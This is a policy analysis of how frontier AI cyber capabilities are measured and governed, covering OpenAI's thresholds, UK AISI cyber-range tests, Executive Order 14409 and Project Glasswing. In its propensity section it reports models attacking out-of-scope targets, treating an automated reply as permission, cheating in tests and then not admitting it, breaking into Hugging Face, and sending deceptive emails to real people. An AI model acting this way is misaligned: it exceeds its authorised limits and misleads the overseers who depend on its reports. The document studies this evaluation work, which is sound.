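Several developers define levels of capability in advance and attach precautions to each, because success rates and time horizons do not specify what precautions to take. OpenAI does so in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, where the upper levels for cybersecurity are High and Critical.

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. The second is that it can devise and carry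 out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm in place before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage before release. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

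The company had begun treating Astra as if it were at the higher level before it was sure. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and had monitors check the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. At release, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

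The evidence for the decision combined test scores with expert judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. But OpenAI did not publish a score at which a model becomes Critical, or define how many systems count as "many".

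Other testers' results show why words such as "many" matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at the Easy, Medium and Hard levels, but most Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. These results only weakly support the claim about "many" well-defended systems. UK AISI's later result on Zero Energy fits the second condition better, because the models received only a goal and, according to the institute, devised new techniques to reach it. However, the network was simulated.

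OpenAI writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The US government has its own classified cyber threshold for designating models. OpenAI deserves credit for delaying parts of Astra's development and release. But a Critical rating also signals to customers that the product is unusually capable, so OpenAI had something to gain from announcing it.

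A company's levels also bind only that company. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to become able to solve Zero Energy during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. By then OpenAI's limits on Astra would do much less to keep that ability from attackers.

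### Effort, safeguards and the version tested

A model's results can vary greatly depending on how hard testers try to draw out its ability. UK AISI caps its time horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens but allows 100 million on the ranges, where Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest time horizon tasks every time under the lower cap, and also solved the sixth every time when the cap was removed.

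UK AISI keeps the token cap so that models from different years can be compared, but acknowledges that it understates what they can do. It understates recent models the most, since they gain the most from extra tokens. The institute later reported that raising the limits on computing also changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so the doubling time depends partly on the budget the testers chose.

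Better software around the model, or a person steering it, could raise the scores further. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, although many criminals would probably use them that way. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved a range that the earlier version had failed, even though there was no new product launch. A company that tests a model once and then keeps training it may therefore release a more capable model than the one it tested.

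UK AISI also tests models with their safeguards off to find out what they could do for someone who got past those safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI objected to a hasty reading of the Zero Energy result, pointing out that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter protections. This is a fair point about ordinary users, but the protections are not complete. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

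A threshold based on a test score therefore has to specify the budget, the tools, the version and whether the safeguards are on. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by testing its model half-heartedly.

### Networks without defenders

Low budgets make models look weaker than they are, but testing them without defenders makes them look more dangerous. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

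Zero Energy was meant to be more realistic, and in some ways it was. Its machines had automated protection, administrators had a separate workstation, and internal traffic was encrypted or signed. But no human or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. The network also had no cloud services or real users, its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the testers had switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation.

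The testers also made an error in the network's setup that let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's admission that this amounted to "a position of assumed compromise". The error weakens any claim that the models can break into such a network from outside. It affects the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access and still failed every time.

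UK AISI said the findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since more computing power or better tools might have improved their results. But the findings don't establish a minimum for what the models could do to a real company, where a security team might notice and stop them.

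According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations on their own. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. That advice seems sensible, because reviewing old assumptions is worthwhile even if the danger is smaller than the test suggested.

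### Tests that models outgrow

A test cannot distinguish between models that pass all of it. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in UK AISI's time horizon suite on every attempt, even with the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so if a law set its threshold at 24 hours, this suite could not show whether a model had reached it. The estimates for long tasks were already uncertain because they depended on only those six tasks, for which the institute had few human timings.

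UK AISI had expected to use Zero Energy for months, but may now need a harder test sooner than it can build one. It plans a new version with stronger isolation between parts of the network and separate starting points inside and outside the network.

More testers could share the work. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that a shortage of openly available cyber ranges makes it hard to spot new risks early. It presents a public set with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, plus eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines.

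One weakness of public tests is that their answers can end up in models' training data. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so it built an internal test from 20 flaws that became known more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A private test avoids the problem for longer, but outsiders can't rerun it to check the result, so a regulator has to trust the score the company reports when the test belongs to the developer.

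### What a model can do and what it does unasked

All of these tests measure capability, which is what a model can do when told to attack. Propensity is what a model tends to do without such an instruction. A very capable model may never attack unless told to, while a weaker one may often overstep its limits, so a score for one property does not measure the other.

In September 2026, UK AISI gave models a simulated security test to measure their propensity to attack software outside its scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After the testers rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment,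 GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a workplace, it would be hard to defend either an employee who did the same or a manager who had set up that reply.

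The percentages do not predict how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The testers had switched off the classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. For example, it might have taken more risks because it inferred that nobody could be hurt. Still, after reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, the institute thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

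OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. The company gave them very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. On 1 September, four weeks before UK AISI published its figures, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

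Both results may be correct. OpenAI based its test on the July break-in at Hugging Face and had since used lessons from that incident in its safety work on Astra. A model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct and still commit another, so it is hard to verify a developer's assurance that its model stays within its limits with a single test. UK AISI noted that its own method, which draws on past incidents, does not help predict failures that no earlier model has shown.

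Misbehaviour can also distort measurements of capability. In July the institute reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests by taking prohibited or out-of-scope actions to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. Testers who check only whether a model reached its goal may record a forbidden shortcut as skill, so they also have to examine how it got there.

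Some of the models' unsanctioned actions have affected real people and organisations. In its account of one episode, OpenAI explained that UK AISI had given agents live internet access in one of its own tests so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but removes a resource that a real attacker would have.

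## Government access to models before release

UK AISI could run its tests because developers chose to give it their models. Government testers in the United States also depended on agreements with individual companies until June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order made early access part of a national cyber programme run largely by security agencies, and kept participation voluntary for companies. Later that month, the Commerce Department used a different power to force two models off the market.

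### The CAISI agreements

The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 promised government testers access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes that wording and points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

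In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI examine new models before release for risks related to cybersecurity, misuse and national security more broadly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists five companies across the two rounds, not including Meta or any Chinese developer.

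These agreements have some advantages over what came later. CAISI is a civilian body, its remit extends beyond hacking, and it can keep testing a model after release, when users have had time to find new ways round the safeguards. But the centre is small and its leadership has been unstable. According to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish published by América TeVé, it hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

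### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA 60 days to design a scheme with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
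2. The government assesses the model's cyber capabilities through a classified benchmarking process and compares the result with a threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether to designate the model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
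5. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Any AI developer may take part. The order sets no minimum size, does not limit the scheme to US companies, and does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. It also does not define a covered frontier model beyond the classified threshold, so a company may have to ask whether the scheme applies to it.

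Keeping the benchmark secret keeps its questions out of training data and stops foreign intelligence services from seeing a detailed list of what the NSA considers dangerous. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA chose a sensible amount of computing power, set of tools and model version for its tests. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies.

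The NSA knows a lot about hacking, partly because it breaks into foreign computer systems itself. It is therefore competent to judge a model's abilities, and it could also use them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive as well as defensive uses. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, so an agency that reviews a developer's model for safety may also be a customer for it.

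The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground, though CAISI might still examine it under its own agreements. The order also does not mention propensity, so a moderately skilled model that often acts outside the limits set for it could fall below the threshold.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers a week still meets the terms. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. Developers can attach conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order does not set a pass mark or require a developer to wait for the results, and it gives the agencies no power to delay a release if they find something alarming.

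Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause, often described as a ban on licensing, only prevents officials from treating Section 3 as a source of licensing power. It does not remove any power they hold under other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the government was running a licensing scheme would have to sue under another law.

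### Why 90 days became 30

The administration considered much stricter versions. In the spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans that one early draft would have made mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A voluntary draft in May gave the government up to 90 days, and Trump abandoned it. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had wanted to cut the period to 14 days.

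Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30-day review period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, explained why opponents of regulation could accept it. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he wrote that companies could fit a 30-day review alongside their other preparations for a launch without delaying it. He had checked with the lawyers that these were calendar days, because "in the AI race, every day counts".

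The pace of progress makes his concern understandable. If the cyber time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, 90 days is almost two-thirds of the doubling time. A rival outside the scheme could overtake a company that held back a finished model for that long.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on how well the testers have prepared. They can run existing tests several times and read the transcripts in a month, but designing hard new tests takes longer. UK AISI needed five months to build one, Zero Energy.

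Sacks also wrote that the scheme was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not for every new version. The order contains no such limit. Once a model passes a fixed threshold, its successors will probably pass it too, so the NSA would have to keep raising the threshold to get the result Sacks described. Version numbers are also a poor guide to capability, as the two versions of Mythos Preview had shown.

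### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In mid-June, while the agencies were still designing the voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with foreign nationals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that the department was concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both models and made changes to meet the objections. The Congressional Research Service also states that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

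The power came from export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Gao (2026) attributes the directive to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau draws most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so that act is the likely legal basis, but neither Gao nor the Congressional Research Service names a statute or regulation. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House in a letter to justify the restrictions.

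A US export rule restricting foreigners' access to an AI model could also cut off Americans. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even when both parties are in the United States. An AI company has foreign customers and usually foreign engineers, and it can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a business account, so the quickest way to be sure of complying is to switch the model off for everyone.

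The reported reason for the directive would apply to almost any model, since UK AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. If a safeguard that someone might circumvent justifies a suspension, the government could suspend any sufficiently capable model, and developers would struggle to know beforehand how strong their safeguards must be. The department may have had a more specific weakness in mind. If so, publishing the details before the weakness was fixed would have been unwise, but the department could have published its standard afterwards.

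Gao reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the end of June to a few trusted partners, and that officials approved access case by case. The wider launch followed on 9 July. Later in July, Google announced that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

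### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They apparently had not seen the final details, because Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the next day that they were still waiting for them. More than ten companies sent staff to a White House meeting that day to go through the document. Forlini could not establish whether the document was final, since attendees discussed holding another event about it.

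The administration then decided not to publish the framework. The order makes the benchmark and threshold secret but doesn't classify the framework, so policymakers had expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a model qualifies if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. One of her sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A mix of administration officials carries out the review, with no single agency in charge. Gao adds that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were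 jointly leading the work with the companies because the White House had not made any one department or official responsible for it.

Companies reportedly have to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, whereas the government could previously test unfinished versions. This makes it more likely that the released model is the one the government tested, but it also delays the testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were partly running on an unreleased model, and a review in the last month before launch would not have stopped them.

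The framework may reduce that risk during the review. Submitted models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and the company's own employees have limited access. Nolan points out that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. The government would briefly restrict that use under this framework, but only after the company has had months to use the model as it likes.

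Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend. Gao reports that Trump's advisers told companies at the meeting that the government would not start voluntary tests of these models for now. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, which would probably not have sent them to the NSA. US companies might have done so, but the exclusion removes that option.

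Smaller developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps or hurts them. They avoid a review that takes time and staff, but customers may come to prefer models that look "government-approved". Secrecy adds to the disadvantage, since companies that have not read the terms must decide whether to opt in without knowing what they require. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication in September, and that the White House had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

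The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public did not know which models it covers or who may read it. There has been no sign of its release since. The administration does choose to publish some terms, such as the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December for companies that had signed the September accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

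### Whether a voluntary review can work as a licence

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the framework amounted to soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model poses a national security risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications".

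According to this argument, developers would submit to review even if officials threatened no one. Suppose a developer is thinking of releasing a finished model without a review. It knows that the Commerce Department has forced a competitor to withdraw two models, and that the same officials will decide whether to do so again. It also sells to the government, or hopes to. The developer would rather accept a 30-day review than risk losing the model after launch, so it submits the model. If the officials then ask for changes or a smaller first release, the developer has the same reasons to agree, and the outcome is close to what a licensing law would produce.

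Defenders of the framework can point out that it differs from a licensing law. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, whereas a licensing law makes it illegal to release an unlicensed product. To stop a release, the government would also have to use another legal power, and a court could rule that the power does not cover it. Sacks described the order as something companies could comply with without delaying a launch, which assumes that the final decision remains theirs.

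The events of June support the critics more than the defenders, but they don't prove the critics' whole argument. The Commerce Department acted before the framework existed, so it cannot have been punishing Anthropic for staying out of it. Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the government since 2024, but the agreement did not protect it. This suggests that cooperation does not guarantee protection against suspension, which somewhat weakens the incentive to cooperate. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to a licence, because officials reportedly decided who could use the model before its wider launch. A clearer test would come if a developer declined the review and released a covered model anyway.

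A licensing law would also give developers some protections they now lack, since such laws usually set published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Under the current arrangement, a company bears much of the burden of a licence but cannot check whether officials have treated it the same as its rivals. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the government a say in who gets early access could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Shortly before the launch of Mythos Preview, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

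Several large developers would accept binding rules. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Gao, while Google would prefer voluntary audits verified by an industry-backed body under federal supervision. The Decoder attributes OpenAI's position to both safety concerns and self-interest, since large companies can afford a review more easily than small ones. That seems right, and it is a reason to design the rules carefully rather than to have none.

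Some members of Congress want to move the work out of the security agencies. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal framework, and one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that the public should be able to see and question how the government oversees AI. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has proposed a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms largely police themselves under government supervision. Either proposal would make clear who is in charge, but Bessent's would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews.

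### Proposals to strengthen the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends two changes that would keep the order's voluntary approach. The main concern is that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

To address this, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations that universities or non-profits run for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final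 decision. This arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services after an assessor has examined them.

The order provides no criteria for selecting trusted partners. The other recommendation is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

Outside assessors could catch technical errors, such as a test that gives a model too little computing power to show what it can do. They would be less useful against political pressure, because the centres named are independent of AI companies but depend on government sponsors, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The federation acknowledges that another layer of review takes time and money, and a 30-day maximum leaves little room for it. The assessors would probably have to check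 the benchmark in advance and then review only borderline models.

Publishing the partner criteria would be easier and cost very little. It would also partly answer Londoño's objection, because a rejected company could compare itself with those accepted. Neither recommendation would make the August framework public, though publishing it would help smaller developers more than anything else on the list.

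### British testers and US security decisions

The June directive, which banned sharing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with foreign nationals, also affected people who had no part in the dispute. UK AISI is a foreign government body, and most of its staff are presumably not US citizens, so the ban would have covered its testers as well as foreign criminals. Anthropic's decision to disable both models would have cut the testers off in any case. If US officials approved each early user of GPT-5.6, as Gao reports, UK AISI would also have needed their consent to test that model before its launch.

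The interruption was short. Nolan reports that UK AISI tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so for Mythos 5 it lasted about six weeks at most. By autumn the institute was again testing models before release, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

The British government has no evident guarantee that it will keep this access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, and the UK did not respond to requests for comment. Conner asked in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order's timetable implies that it would receive a covered model only after the US government had finished with it. British testers might then have at most a few days before launch.

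UK AISI's access depends on good relations with companies that must obey US law, so a US directive could block it. A British statute requiring developers to submit their models would not remove this problem. If a US directive forbade what the statute required, a developer would have to break one of them or keep its model out of the UK, and it would probably choose to stay on good terms with the US government.

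An agreement between the two governments would be more useful. US export law already has exceptions for some transfers to allied governments, so the Commerce Department could presumably write one for safety testing. The United States would benefit too. In its July tests, UK AISI found that the models had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails to real people. It published these findings after CAISI had stopped publishing its own assessments. A directive that treats such a tester like any other foreign user may delay the discovery of the weaknesses that worried the Commerce Department.

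## Early access for defenders and the repair of software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not make the model generally available. It gave access to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws in it before attackers had an equally capable model. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) counts 12 companies in the founding agreement, called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, and in June it added about 150 more.

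The argument for limited release is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Once users have installed a repair, attackers can't use that flaw against them. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The value of early access therefore depends mainly on how much defenders can repair in that time.

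OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra into tiers, reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly lets security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards. Tiered access can reach many more people than an invitation list, but the developer has to work out who is asking, and a request from a hired security tester can look exactly like one from a criminal.

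### One flaw from discovery to installation

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a free software library that billions of devices use to encrypt connections. The model built an attack that forged certificates, the digital documents with which a website proves its identity. With it, a criminal could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the stages that such a flaw goes through:

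1. Discovery. The model examines the code and produces a candidate, which may or may not be a real flaw.
2. Validation. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a repair already exists and writes a report.
3. Private disclosure. The report goes to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
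4. Patch. The maintainers write a repair and release it, which took two weeks on average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. The wolfSSL maintainers had done so by 22 May.
5. Installation. Manufacturers have to put the repaired library into their own products, and the owners of those products have to install the update.

The last stage is the most dangerous, because attackers can compare the old code with the patched code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one criminal operation in which an AI agent turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help.

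Organisations also have good reasons not to install every update immediately. A Microsoft security update in April 2026 could make some of the servers that manage a company's logins restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue another update to fix the problem.

### Where the queue forms

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. These were the totals on 2 November:

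| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about one in six candidate flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws were still unreported. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

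In May, Anthropic reasonably explained the low number of patches by saying that most reports were still within the 90-day window. That explanation has since weakened. In July, Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, by the disclosure expert Katie Moussouris, put the number of valid flaws already reported at nearly 1,600, and the 90 days had run out for all of them by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, about 60 per cent of the group would still be unpatched, though some may have turned out to be duplicates.

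Anthropic has reduced its backlog by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, but the maintainers must then check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he analysed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. This suggests that the firms' review is worth paying for, although curl is only one project and an unusually well-studied one.

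Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck took a harsher view in November. He concluded that fixes had "stalled" because Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, showed only 217 flaws as fixed, just 15 more than in September. But Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 421 patches in an earlier VulnCheck analysis, had gained 208 over the same period. The ledger may simply be behind. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic withholds the details of each finding until its disclosure window closes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also acknowledges that the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding many duplicates.

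Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the report, but this doesn't help anyone count patches now.

Organisations fix flaws much faster when the code is their own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says business customers using a weaker public model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations have paid staff and can go straight from finding a flaw to fixing it, whereas much open-source software depends on volunteers. Moussouris therefore wants governments to fund the maintainers and to consider making commercial vendors liable for flaws. Funding maintainers seems a better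 use of money than more scanning, since fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

For large vendors' products, the backlog has moved to customers, who must install the fixes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Tenable (2026), which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, cites a Verizon report that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. Those figures predate Mythos, so organisations were already falling behind before the number of patches surged.

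AI also makes it harder to keep flaws secret, which private disclosure depends on. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is harder to justify when someone else with a similar model may find it within a week. The team behind OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, says that other researchers have independently found flaws that AI tools had already identified. It now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. In October and November, details of serious flaws in PHP and Java leaked before the planned publication dates, forcing the developers to release patches early.

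### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

One of the two schemes for helping defenders in Executive Order 14409 gives trusted partners early access to a model after the government has done its own review of it. The administration has not published how many partners there are or what they have repaired, so outsiders cannot compare this scheme with Glasswing.

The other is a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form one with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning so that participants didn't all search the same code. It was also to check the flaws they found and set priorities for repairing them. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

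Gold Eagle adds a screening step to an existing system for reporting software flaws. It collects AI-assisted reports, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long passed reports from researchers to software makers. Participation is voluntary. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the main legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September, so companies that joined in July could not count on keeping them past that date.

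In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris said that a clearinghouse could turn "AI noise into defensive signal" if the government ran it well. But she doubted that it could coordinate much scanning, because researchers outside the scheme would go on examining whatever they liked and reporting directly to maintainers. She also thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for the job. Alex Stamos, a security executive, pointed out that Congress had given this role to CISA, which the administration had then stripped of staff and partnerships. Another objection was that industry had set up three coordination schemes of its own within a few months.

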